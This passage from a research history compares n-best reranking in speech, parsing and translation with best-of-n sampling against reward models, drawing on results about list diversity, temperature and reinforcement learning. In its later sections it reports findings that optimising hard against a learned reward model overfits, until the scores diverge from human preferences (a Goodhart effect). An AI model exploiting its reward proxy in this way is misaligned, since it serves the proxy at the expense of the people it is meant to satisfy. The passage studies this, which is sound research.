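- List B adds "it goes not to house", "yes after chambers" and "she never walks there".
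- List C repeats "he is not home" twice and adds "he is not going home".

| List | Distinct strings | Average word changes between two candidates | Word errors in the best candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 1.3 | 1 |
| B | 4 | 4.3 | 1 |
| C | 2 | 0.5 | 0 |

List C is the worst by the first two measures, but it is the only one that could help a reranker. List B has the largest distances because translations can be wrong in many different ways.

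### Why n-best lists are repetitive

A phrase-based translation system can produce the same English sentence in several ways. It can translate "er geht" as "he goes" in one piece, or translate "er" and "geht" separately. There are 32 (2⁵) ways to divide a six-word sentence into consecutive phrases, and all 32 can lead to the same translation if the system has learned all the phrases.

Hasan and colleagues dealt with duplicates by generating 100 times as many paths as they wanted translations. Their program added the results one by one to a prefix tree, in which sentences that begin with the same words share a branch. A repeated sentence follows an existing branch to its end, so the program drops it. The program stops when it has n distinct translations. The factor of 100 was only a proof of concept, and they note that measuring the usual number of duplicates beforehand would have saved much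 of the time.

Gimpel, Batra and colleagues show in *A Systematic Exploration of Diversity in Machine Translation* how much of an N-best list duplicates can take up. On a Chinese–English test set, lists of 1,000 had an oracle BLEU of 46.4. Keeping at most 200 distinct translations from each list gave the same score, and keeping at most 20 gave 44.1, slightly more than the 43.8 of ordinary lists of 200.

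Removing duplicates still leaves many candidates that combine the same few local choices. Huang (2008), in *Forest Reranking*, observes that a list of 50 parse trees typically covers only five or six two-way choices, since five give 32 combinations and six give 64. Suppose a sentence has five places where the second-best option, such as "a" for "the", lowers the base score by 0.3 each. Making all five changes lowers it by 1.5. A candidate that changes only the verb, lowering the score by 2.0, comes 33rd, behind every combination of the small changes. If a longer sentence has ten such places, that candidate comes 849th.

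### Ways to widen a list

Early lists in parsing were also poor because of how the search produced them. A parser normally keeps only the best analysis of each stretch of words, much as a recogniser merges partial sentences. To get lists, Collins turned this merging off and relied on beam search, which left some sentences with only one parse. Charniak and Johnson (2005), in *Coarse-to-fine n-best parsing and MaxEnt discriminative reranking*, kept the merging but stored the 50 best analyses of each stretch. Two neighbouring stretches then give 2,500 combinations, and the parser again keeps the best 50. To save memory, the parser first uses a crude grammar to discard improbable phrases, then applies the full grammar. Producing 50 parses took only two or three times as long as producing one.

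With Charniak and Johnson's parser, the oracle F-measure, which is the score from always choosing the best parse in the list, rose from 89.7 per cent with one parse to 94.8 with ten and 96.8 with 50. Charniak and Johnson trained the same kind of reranker on their own lists and on Collins's, and it reached 91.0 per cent on theirs and 90.4 on his. More varied lists may not explain this difference, because their parser's first choices were already about a point and a half more accurate than those of Collins's parser.

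Huang replaced the list with a packed forest, the parser's equivalent of a lattice. In "I saw him with a mirror", "with a mirror" can modify "saw" or "him", and the forest stores the phrase once for both readings. Features that depend on a single grammar rule are easy to add up over a forest. For features that span several rules, Huang's program works upwards from the words and computes each feature as soon as a subtree contains everything the feature depends on. The program keeps only the 15 best subtrees at each node of the forest, so the search is approximate.

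The forests had an oracle F-measure of 97.8 per cent, compared with 96.7 per cent for lists of 50 candidates, and took up an eighth of the space. After reranking, their results were much closer.

| Candidates | Single-rule features only | All features |
|---|---|---|
| 50 parses | 91.28 | 91.43 |
| 100 parses | | 91.49 |
| Forest | 91.25 | 91.69 |

With only the simpler features, the forest did no better than the lists, despite its better oracle. Huang suspects that unstable perceptron training affected this comparison. The forest did better only when the scorer also had the features that span several rules.

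These methods search the generator's own output more thoroughly. In *Better N-best Translations through Generative n-gram Language Models*, Chen, Federico and Cettolo instead built new translations from pieces of the old ones. Their program collects every four-word sequence in the list and extends a partial sentence by one word whenever its last three words match the first three of a sequence. From "the man said that he is not going home" and "the woman said that he is not at home", it can make "the man said that he is not at home". In one real case, the system's first choice had unemployment rising to 10.1 per cent from 10.3, and expanding the list produced a version with the figures in the right order.

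On the 2005 Chinese–English test set, reranking 5,000 ordinary candidates gave a BLEU score of 32.2. Reranking 3,000 ordinary candidates and 2,000 new ones gave 32.5, and 15 per cent of the winning translations were new. The gain is hard to attribute to the new candidates, because the scorers for the two kinds of list used different features and NIST, a related metric, fell slightly. The new candidates also had no base score of their own, so the program gave each one an average from the original list. The base score therefore could not penalize a new candidate for being improbable.

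Another way to get candidates from beyond the top of the ranking is to sample paths from the lattice according to the probabilities the system gives them. Chatterjee and Cancedda (2010), in *Minimum Error Rate Training by Sampling the Translation Lattice*, did this to tune weights with Och's method, not to choose final translations. They translated French, Spanish and German to and from English. The table averages their six BLEU scores on test sentences.

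| Candidates added in each round of tuning | Average BLEU |
|---|---|
| 100 best | 28.8 |
| 100 random | 28.2 |
| 200 best | 28.9 |
| 200 random | 29.3 |
| 100 best and 100 random | 29.7 |

A hundred random candidates did worse than the hundred best in every translation direction, and the mixture always did best. Chatterjee and Cancedda argue that this is because tuning needs both varied candidates and good ones, and a small random sample may lack the good ones.

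Gimpel and colleagues penalised similarity directly. Their system translates each sentence up to 20 times, each time looking for the translation with the highest value of

base score − λ × (number of word sequences shared with the earlier translations)

The sequences were six or seven words long in the settings that gave the best oracle, so the penalty applies to long repeated stretches, not short ones. The penalty has the form of an additional n-gram language model, so an existing translation system can use it without changing the search. Because every diverse translation requires a new search, Gimpel and colleagues stopped at 20 and then took the 50 best candidates from each search. The table gives oracle BLEU for translation into English.

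| List | Arabic | Chinese | German |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice only | 50.1 | 36.9 | 21.8 |
| 20 best | 54.0 | 40.3 | 24.7 |
| 20 best, duplicates removed | 56.6 | 44.1 | 26.7 |
| 20 diverse | 58.5 | 46.4 | 28.6 |
| 1,000 best | 59.8 | 46.4 | 29.8 |
| 20 diverse, 50 best from each | 63.2 | 50.6 | 31.6 |

Twenty diverse translations were nearly as good as 1,000 ordinary ones by this measure. More than half of their advantage over 20 ordinary ones came from having no duplicates. The better oracle scores led to only small gains after reranking. With all the features, the longest diverse lists beat the 1,000-best lists by 0.6 BLEU points for Arabic and 0.1 for Chinese and German.

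The benefit also depended on how good the system's first choice was for a given sentence. When it was good, the typical candidate on a diverse list was worse than on an ordinary one. Gimpel and colleagues paid people to write one good English sentence from three machine translations without seeing the original. Diverse translations helped them when the system's first choice was poor, but ordinary ones were better when it was good.

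### Independent samples and temperature

In best-of-n sampling, similar sentences cannot fill the sample just by ranking highest, but the same likely answer can still be drawn more than once. In the earlier German example, where the four translations have probabilities of 50, 30, 18 and 2 per cent, four draws give only 2.3 distinct translations on average.

Developers control how much the samples vary with a setting called the temperature, τ. Before each draw, the program raises the probability of every possible next word to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to add up to 1. A temperature above 1 makes unlikely words more common. Near 0, the model gives almost the same answer every time, so additional samples add little. Chatterjee and Cancedda suggested the same adjustment for drawing paths from a lattice.

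For simplicity, suppose a temperature of 2 applies to whole sentences in the German example. The probabilities become 39, 30, 23 and 8 per cent, and four draws give 2.6 distinct translations on average. The chance that the correct one is among them stays at 76 per cent, but the chance of drawing "he never returns home", which the scorer overrates, rises from 8 to 28 per cent. As a result, best-of-4 sampling returns the correct translation 57 per cent of the time instead of 71.

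Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (2026), in *One Temperature to Rule Them All?*, assumed a perfect checker, so their results describe oracle selection. They gave four language models questions in programming, mathematics and reasoning about other people's beliefs, and typically drew 1,500 answers per question at each of 16 to 38 temperatures. For almost every question, the success rate had a single peak, which was at temperature 0 if the model answered correctly there and at a higher temperature if it didn't.

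Harder questions had a narrower range of good temperatures and fewer of them in common, which suggests using several temperatures at once. Orly and colleagues calculated the best possible mixture. For at least some numbers of samples, it was about 10 per cent better than any fixed temperature, but its advantage over a single temperature chosen to suit the number of samples was much smaller.

The temperature that gives the best average over a set of problems can depend on n, although *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) points out that the best temperature for any single problem does not. With a perfect checker, whatever raises the chance that one answer is right also raises the chance that at least one of n is. Suppose that a model solves an easy problem 90 per cent of the time at a low temperature and 50 per cent at a high one, and a hard problem 0.1 per cent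 of the time at the low temperature and 2 per cent at the high one. With one sample, the low temperature has the better average, 45 per cent against 26. With 100 samples, the model is practically certain to solve the easy problem at either temperature, and the high temperature has the better average, 93 per cent against 55.

### Narrower outputs after reinforcement learning

Many developers train a language model with reinforcement learning before sampling from it, which can reduce the variety of its answers. GRPO, a common method, samples several answers to each prompt and makes those with above-average rewards more likely. It rewards good answers individually, so a rare correct approach may almost disappear along with the wrong ones.

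Bagirov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *The Best of N Worlds*, measured the effect on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that writes programs. On the CodeContests problems, GRPO raised the success rate of a single attempt from 21.1 to 25.7 per cent, but the share of problems the model solved at least once in 128 attempts fell from 54.1 to 51.6 per cent. On the LiveCodeBench problems, the single-attempt rate rose from 21.1 to 26.8 per cent and the 128-attempt rate fell from 51.0 to 49.3 per cent.

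Bahlous-Boldi, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Vector Policy Optimization*, propose a training method, VPO, meant to prevent this. The model writes three answers one after another, so later answers can depend on earlier ones, as in the similarity penalty for translation. The reward has several parts, such as one for each paragraph the answer should cite and one for the answer itself. VPO draws 100 random weightings of these parts, takes the score of the best of the three answers under each, and averages those scores. Three copies of one answer usually earn less than three answers that are each strong on a different part.

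The results on MuSiQue, a set of questions that require facts from several paragraphs, include all three measures of diversity. Two answers count as distinct here if they differ in at least one part of the reward, and the distance between them is the sum of the differences.

| Model | Distinct answers among 30 | Average distance | Best of 3 | Best of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 4.04 | 0.63 | 0.310 | 0.423 |
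| GRPO | 1.33 | 0.05 | 0.711 | 0.728 |
| VPO | 3.33 | 0.59 | 0.742 | 0.832 |

The untrained model is the most diverse by every measure, including the gain from extra samples. Going from 3 to 30 answers improves its best score by 0.113, compared with 0.017 after GRPO. But the best of its 30 answers is much worse than the best of three from either trained model, because many of its answers score zero. Average distance is also misleading among trained models. Rewarding the sum of the three answers' scores produces an average distance of 0.81, greater than VPO's, but a best-of-30 score of only 0.633.

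On a task of finding routes through small mazes, the ranking was different. After GRPO, the model gave practically the same route every time, so its score stayed at 0.432 however many samples it drew. The untrained model scored lower with three samples, at 0.341, but overtook the GRPO model with five. With 30 samples it reached 0.714, better than any trained model, including VPO at 0.593.

A higher temperature restored only part of the lost variety. In a separate set of runs on MuSiQue, raising it from 0.7 to 1.5 improved GRPO's best-of-30 score from 0.767 to 0.788, still well below VPO's lowest score of 0.847. On a set of reasoning puzzles, it narrowed the gap from 0.034 to 0.014.

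### Training for the best of n

Bagirov and colleagues trained a model to maximise the expected highest reward among k answers. They sample more than k answers to a problem and, for every group of k among them, credit each answer in the group with the group's highest reward.

Suppose that k is 2 and four answers have rewards of 0, 0.2, 0.5 and 1. The answer with a reward of 0.5 belongs to three pairs, whose highest rewards are 0.5, 0.5 and 1, so its credit is their average, 0.67. The credits of all four, in order, are 0.57, 0.57, 0.67 and 1, with a mean of 0.70. Ordinary training would make the third answer more likely, because its reward is above the average of 0.425. In training for the best of two, a mediocre answer matters little because a better one is often available. The third answer's credit is therefore below the mean, and training makes it slightly less likely.

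The exact calculation applies only while the answers come from the current version of the model. Reusing a batch of answers for several updates saves computation but requires a correction for the change in each answer's probability. The exact correction involves far too many groups to be practical, but Bagirov and colleagues derived an approximation that holds when the probabilities have changed only a little.

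Training used eight answers per problem and testing used 128, with the share of tests that a program passed as the reward. On CodeContests, the best of 128 programs passed 71.0 per cent of the tests before training, 70.1 per cent after ordinary training with the same number of updates, and 71.8 per cent with the new method. A single program passed 31.7, 40.1 and 37.0 per cent respectively, so the new method improved single answers less than ordinary training did. The gain for the best of 128 was larger on a set of simple Python exercises, from 61.9 to 71.0 per cent.

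Ordinary reinforcement learning does not always make the best of 128 worse. On LiveCodeBench, four passes of it raised the share of tests passed from 59.8 to 62.7 per cent, slightly above the new method's 61.6 per cent after one pass.

### When more diversity makes the choice worse

In the earlier model of selection, the expected quality of the chosen answer is μ plus ρσ times the expected maximum, so a wider spread helps more when the scorer correlates better with quality. Suppose that readers grade answers from 0 to 100, and that a higher temperature raises the standard deviation σ from 10 to 12 but lowers the average μ by 3 points. With 100 candidates, the expected maximum is 2.51, so the wider spread adds 5 points for an oracle, a net gain of 2. For a scorer whose correlation with quality is 0.3, it adds only 1.5 points, a net loss of 1.5. The higher temperature improves the expected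 quality of the chosen answer only if the correlation is above 0.6.

This loss occurs even if the scorer isn't especially prone to overrating bad answers. If a higher temperature also spreads the scores of wrong answers more than those of right ones, the tail competition described earlier would increase the loss.

In an experiment on Arabic, Gimpel and colleagues trained one reranker on ordinary lists and another on diverse lists, then tested each on both kinds. This design separates the candidates' effect on a reranker's training from their effect on its choices. The BLEU scores were as follows.

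| Training lists | Tested on ordinary lists | Tested on diverse lists |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 51.2 | 50.5 |
| Diverse | 51.7 | 51.8 |

When a reranker trained on ordinary lists chose from diverse ones, BLEU fell by 0.7 points, although the diverse lists' oracle score was 3.4 points higher. Gimpel and colleagues suggest that the reranker had overfitted to the narrow range of translations on ordinary lists. Training on diverse lists removed the problem and raised BLEU on ordinary test lists by 0.5 points. Using diverse lists for testing as well added only 0.1. Most of the benefit therefore came from training the reranker on more kinds of translation, so a developer can generate diverse lists, which are slow to produce, once for training and use fast ordinary lists afterwards. However, the differences are small and come from a single language pair.

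A reward model trained on answers at one temperature may have the same difficulty with answers at a higher one. The language-model experiments above do not test this, because they selected and graded answers by the same measure. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues used a reward model on UltraFeedback, a set of general prompts, where VPO's best of 50 scored 0.776 and GRPO's 0.779. The five parts of that reward rose and fell almost together, so there were few trade-offs for different answers to cover. But the same reward model again both selected and graded the answers, so the result could not show whether it scored the more varied ones too highly. A direct test would keep the reward model fixed, vary the temperature, and have people or an independent measure grade the selected answers.

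## Whether best-of-n sampling descends from reranking

Calling reranking a precursor of best-of-n sampling can mean that the procedure is the same, that researchers working on each met the same difficulties, or that those working on best-of-n sampling learned from the earlier work on reranking. Only the third is a claim about descent. The first two could be true even if the researchers had never read each other's work, because anyone with several imperfect outputs and a way to score them may think of returning the best.

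### A ranker trained on human ratings in 2001

One objection to the first claim is that rerankers learned from references, while reward models learn from human judgements. Sentence planning is an early exception. A telephone system that books flights may need to confirm that a caller is going to Dallas and ask when the caller wants to leave. It can do this in one sentence or two, and in either order.

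Marilyn Walker, Owen Rambow and Monica Rogati described a trainable planner for such choices in 2001. A simple, partly random generator produced a list of possible sentence plans, and people rated them. A program then learned from the ratings to rank new plans and pick the top one. On average, people rated the plan it picked only 5 per cent below the best plan on the list.

This planner resembles best-of-n sampling more closely than the speech and translation systems of the time do. Its ranker learned from people's opinions and needed no reference, and it generated candidates randomly instead of taking them from the top of a ranking. The main difference is scale, since the planner worked on a narrow task and its ranker used hand-designed features.

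Ordinary rerankers used the same learning algorithm, RankBoost. In *Reranking an N-Gram Supertagger*, Chen, Bangalore and colleagues (2002) mention both Collins's parse reranker and the sentence planner as earlier successes of RankBoost. They applied it to a third task, choosing a detailed grammatical label for each word from eight candidates. Accuracy rose from 80.2 to 81.7 per cent, while a perfect choice among the candidates would have reached 91.7. Collins and Rambow both co-wrote the paper, so at least some reranking researchers knew by 2002 that human ratings could replace references.

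The other differences in procedure are smaller. Best-of-n sampling draws its candidates independently and drops the base score, but like reranking, it scores finished outputs and returns the one with the highest score.

### Similar difficulties and a similar remedy

The first major experiment with best-of-n sampling against a reward model gives strong evidence that the method shares difficulties with reranking. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) at OpenAI trained reward models on human comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts, and used them mainly to train the generator by reinforcement learning. As they optimised harder against an early reward model, people liked the summaries more at first and then less, until the reward model's predictions ran opposite to human preferences. They wrote that the optimisation "overfits".

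They also compared their reward models with ROUGE, a measure of word overlap with a reference summary, by drawing up to 2,048 summaries per post and keeping the one that scored highest. Reranking researchers would call selection by ROUGE an oracle. Human approval peaked sooner and at a much lower level with ROUGE than with the reward models, and the data suggest that it then fell faster. The Johns Hopkins team had tried to check its oracle translations by hand and reached no clear result. The human judgments of these summaries were clearer, and they show that heavy selection can give poor results even when the score is based on a human answer.

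The remedy also resembled Och's tuning method, which kept adding new candidates to its lists. Stiennon and colleagues sent labellers summaries that an earlier reward model had ranked first among 8 to 512 samples, then trained the next reward model on the enlarged collection.

Gao and colleagues estimate what such rounds could gain when the generator is trained by reinforcement learning. In their experiments, the gain in gold score at distance d from the original generator was about

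d × (α − β log d)

where d is again the square root of the divergence, and α and β are constants for this kind of training. If the training proceeds in k equal rounds, each with a fresh reward model, every round covers a distance of d/k. The total gain is

k × (d/k) × (α − β log(d/k)) = d × (α − β log d + β log k)

so the extra rounds add βd log k. With invented values of β = 0.2 and d = 4, four rounds would add 1.1. The calculation assumes that α and β stay the same from round to round and that the distances add up. Gao and colleagues did not test it.

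None of this shows contact between the fields, because the same problem arises wherever people select strongly on an imperfect measure. Stiennon and colleagues cite similar behaviour in an earlier summarisation paper and in robotics. Gao and colleagues start from Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, and cite social science from 1969 and economics from 1975. They treat overfitting as a special case, in which the proxy is the score on a finite set of examples and the true goal includes performance on new ones. By that definition, the perceptron that did well on 993 Chinese sentences and badly on others had a version of the reward model's problem. The likeness is also partial, because results from reranking mostly levelled off, while those from reward models declined.

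### What the founding papers cite

Three papers did much to establish best-of-n sampling with reward models, and none of them cites work on n-best reranking in speech recognition or machine translation.

Stiennon and colleagues list 73 references. One of these, a 2019 paper on dialogue discussed below, includes an n-best reranker, but they cite it for its use of human feedback in training. Two others come from research on speech and translation: a 1977 report on speech understanding, cited for beam search, and a paper on translation measures co-written by Franz Josef Och, cited for ROUGE. They do name research on learning to rank as a source for the reward model. That research orders search results using relevance judgements or records of what people clicked, and the examples they cite go back to 1989.

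The second paper, *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021), presents a system that searches the web and writes answers with citations. One of the paper's 30 references concerns Watson, the IBM system that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. Watson also ranked many candidate answers with a trained scorer, but Nakano and colleagues cite it for its use of outside knowledge. Gao and colleagues list 56 references. They write in their introduction that best-of-n sampling is "also known as rejection sampling or reranking", but they cite no source for either name.

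The lists suggest that the reward model and the reranker both come from work on learning to rank, rather than one from the other. RankBoost was a general method for learning to rank before Collins adapted it to parsing, and Stiennon and colleagues credit the same broad field.

Judging by the papers, the selection step seems to have come from reinforcement learning and sampling. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, had already trained a reward model and used it to train a generator. They asked people to pick the best of four continuations of a text and trained the reward model to maximise the probability of the pick among all four, which is Roark and colleagues' log-likelihood on a list of four. To find the most reward a generator could achieve at a given divergence, they drew a large number of continuations and weighted each by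 exp(r/β). They used the term "rejection sampling" for redrawing a continuation until it had a full stop in the right place.

A year later, several of the same people took the short step from there to keeping the highest-scoring sample. Stiennon and colleagues explain best-of-n sampling in an appendix, where they call it an "(inefficient) optimization technique" for testing measures. They liked it because it is simple and depends only on the order of the scores. Nakano and colleagues then presented it as an alternative to reinforcement learning that needs no further training, and it worked better. People preferred the best of 64 answers to a single answer from the same model 68 per cent of the time, compared with 58 per cent for the model trained by reinforcement learning.

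This makes it plausible that best-of-n sampling was developed separately from reranking, but the missing citations are weak evidence that the researchers did not know about reranking. All three papers come from OpenAI and share authors, so their omissions are not independent evidence. Researchers also often leave out citations for techniques they consider obvious.

Some people at OpenAI had experience with speech recognition or machine translation. Dario Amodei, a co-author of the 2019 and 2020 papers, had worked on speech recognition at Baidu. Ilya Sutskever, a founder of OpenAI, had published a well-known paper on neural translation with Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le in 2014. In one experiment, the new network reranked lists of 1,000 translations from an older system, which raised BLEU from 33.3 to 36.5. Sutskever did not co-write any of the three papers on best-of-n sampling, and working at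 the same company does not prove that the idea was passed on. Still, given this experience, it is hard to believe that nobody at OpenAI had heard of reranking.

### Possible links through dialogue and translation

The most substantial intermediate work is *Towards Coherent and Engaging Spoken Dialog Response Generation Using Automatic Conversation Evaluators* (Yi, Goel and colleagues, 2019), which both Ziegler and colleagues and Stiennon and colleagues cite. It used conversations from the Alexa Prize, Amazon's chatbot competition. Annotators answered four yes-or-no questions about each reply, such as whether it was on topic and whether they wanted to continue the conversation. Neural networks learned to predict the answers.

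Yi and colleagues used these predictions in two ways. In one, a beam search produced the 15 best replies, and a reranker combined the four predictions for each into a single score. In the other, the predictions served as an additional objective in training the generator. Four annotators then rated 250 exchanges from 1 to 5.

| System | Coherence | Engagement |
|---|---|---|
| Generator alone | 2.34 | 1.80 |
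| Reranking | 2.42 | 2.16 |
| Further training | 2.36 | 1.87 |
| Both | 2.55 | 2.31 |

The reranker has elements of both the old method and the new. Its features came from human judgements, but its training labels came from BLEU scores, which ranked pairs of replies by their similarity to the reply the chatbot had actually given. Yi and colleagues cite other dialogue systems that rank candidate replies, including one whose ranker learned from user feedback.

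So a paper with an n-best reranker is a precursor of best-of-n sampling, but neither OpenAI paper mentions the reranker when citing it. Ziegler and colleagues describe the work as learning rewards from people to fine-tune dialogue models, and Stiennon and colleagues list it among works that use human feedback as a reward for training.

There is also a personal link. Yi and colleagues discuss a 2017 model that predicts human scores for dialogue replies. Ryan Lowe, who was first author on that work, later co-wrote the summarisation paper. But the 2017 model was built to evaluate replies, and anyone with such a model might think of using it to select them.

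Translation offers a second path. *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning* (2018), led by Julia Kreutzer, trained a neural translation system from human judgements of its output. "Bandit feedback" means that the system receives a judgement of its own translation but is never given a correct one. The paper examines how reliably people give such judgements and how well a learned estimate of the reward can approximate them. It built on experiments with simulated feedback, some of them by Artem Sokolov. An Artem Sokolov, apparently the same person, wrote a 2012 paper on n-best reranking with two co-authors, which is listed in *Re-Ranking*, a bibliography of translation research.

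The connection here is also the reward. The translation researchers used their reward estimates to train the generator, not to choose among finished translations. Stiennon and colleagues cite a different 2018 paper by Kreutzer, on feedback from users of a translation system, in connection with training.

The two groups did read each other's work. *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks* (2020) objects that the work on summaries and language models had not evaluated how reliable people's pairwise preferences were. This is too harsh, since Stiennon and colleagues report that labellers agreed with one another on 72 per cent of comparisons in their training data, and with the researchers on about 73 per cent. But they did not test whether comparisons are more reliable than ratings on a five-point scale, which is what the critics wanted to know.

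A Google chatbot came close to best-of-n sampling by a different route. *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (2020) uses a method called sample-and-rank, which draws several replies independently and keeps one. But it ranks them by the generator's own probability, as *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot* (2020) explains, so in reranking terms the base score is the only feature.

With 20 samples, the share of replies that people found sensible and specific was about 10 percentage points higher than with a single sample. With 400 samples, the replies made less sense. Selecting heavily on the base score alone can therefore fail, even though that score seems to have protected rerankers. One possible reason is repetition, since a language model often gives high probability to words that have already appeared in the conversation.

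The Google paper, which appeared eight months before the paper by Stiennon and colleagues, suggests trying other ranking functions. Replacing the probability with a reward model would give best-of-n sampling. None of the three OpenAI papers cites the Google paper, so it shows that other researchers were considering similar ideas at the time, but not that OpenAI borrowed from it.

### The case for a real break

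People who see best-of-n sampling as something new can point to the tasks, the scorers and the purpose.

Rerankers were trained to prefer outputs close to a reference, but for many open-ended tasks a reference is a poor target or does not exist. Stiennon and colleagues found that people preferred summaries from their smaller trained model to those the Reddit posters wrote 61 per cent of the time. On news articles, labellers preferred the first three sentences of the article to the reference summary, rating them 6.2 and 5.5 out of 7 on average. The researchers examined 20 cases where the preference was strong. In 13 the reference left out a key point, and in 10 it included information that was not in the article. A scorer trained to prefer closeness to such references would have learned to reward these faults.

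The lack of references is a good reason to collect human judgements, but it does not clearly separate best-of-n sampling from earlier reranking, because the sentence planner of 2001 had no references either.

The scorers changed more. Ziegler and colleagues built their reward model from the same pretrained language model that generated the text, as did Stiennon and colleagues. The larger of Stiennon and colleagues' two main reward models preferred the original summary 97 per cent of the time over a version that swapped the roles of the people in the post. A scorer has to compare the summary with the post to detect such a swap, so features that only count short word sequences in the summary could hardly do it.

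Stiennon and colleagues also tested the generator's log-probability as a predictor of human preferences. On pairs of summaries from models already trained with human feedback, it matched people's choices no more than half the time, while the reward models matched them 62 per cent of the time. This is a practical reason to leave out the log-probability, at least for such outputs. The test does not rule out using it to guard against rare failures, because ordinary pairs contain few of those.

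Still, speech researchers were rescoring lists with neural language models by 2014, so the move to large neural scorers began within reranking. A less noticed difference, the scorer's independence from the generator, may matter more. BBN and Boston University got some improvement, at least on their tuning data, by combining recognisers of different design. A reward model that starts from the same network as the generator may share some of its weaknesses. If so, it will be worst at catching the errors the generator is most likely to make.

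The change of purpose is the best argument for a separate origin. Engineers added rerankers to use features that the search could not. OpenAI's researchers built reward models to train generators, and selection among samples came later, first as a test and then as a substitute for training. Researchers soon combined selection with training. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022) describes a model that rewrote its summaries in response to written comments. A best-of-n step chose among the rewritten versions, and the model was then fine-tuned on the chosen ones, which the user of such a system may never see. People preferred the fine-tuned model's summaries to human ones 51 per cent of the time, give or take 5 points, compared with 44 per cent after fine-tuning on the first drafts.

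But the older field also used scores to adjust the systems that produced the candidates. Och's method used graded lists to set the weights of the search, and Yi and colleagues used the same evaluators to choose replies and to train the generator. When a developer only returns the best of 64 answers, as Nakano and colleagues did, the reward model's earlier purpose does not affect how the answer is chosen.

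### How later authors describe the relation

The term researchers use mostly depends on their field. Translation researchers such as Tan and colleagues kept the word "reranking" when their candidates became independent samples from a language model. Papers on alignment usually write "best-of-n" or "rejection sampling". The term "rejection sampling" is misleading because in statistics it means accepting or rejecting each draw, without comparing it with the others, so that the accepted draws follow a chosen distribution.

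When these papers give a history, they tend to discuss subjects other than reranking. Aouad and colleagues trace the worry about optimising a faulty objective to the mathematician Norbert Wiener in 1960, and name the experiments by Gao and colleagues as the closest empirical forerunner of their own. Liu and colleagues, in their 2026 survey for statisticians, take the model of paired comparisons from Bradley and Terry's 1952 article and credit Ziegler and colleagues with the usual way of turning a language model into a reward model.

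The survey accurately describes the reward model in best-of-n sampling as a reranker, which is useful to statisticians who may know the older term. This description does not show where OpenAI's researchers got the idea. A statement from one of them, or an early draft or internal note that mentions reranking, would be better evidence.
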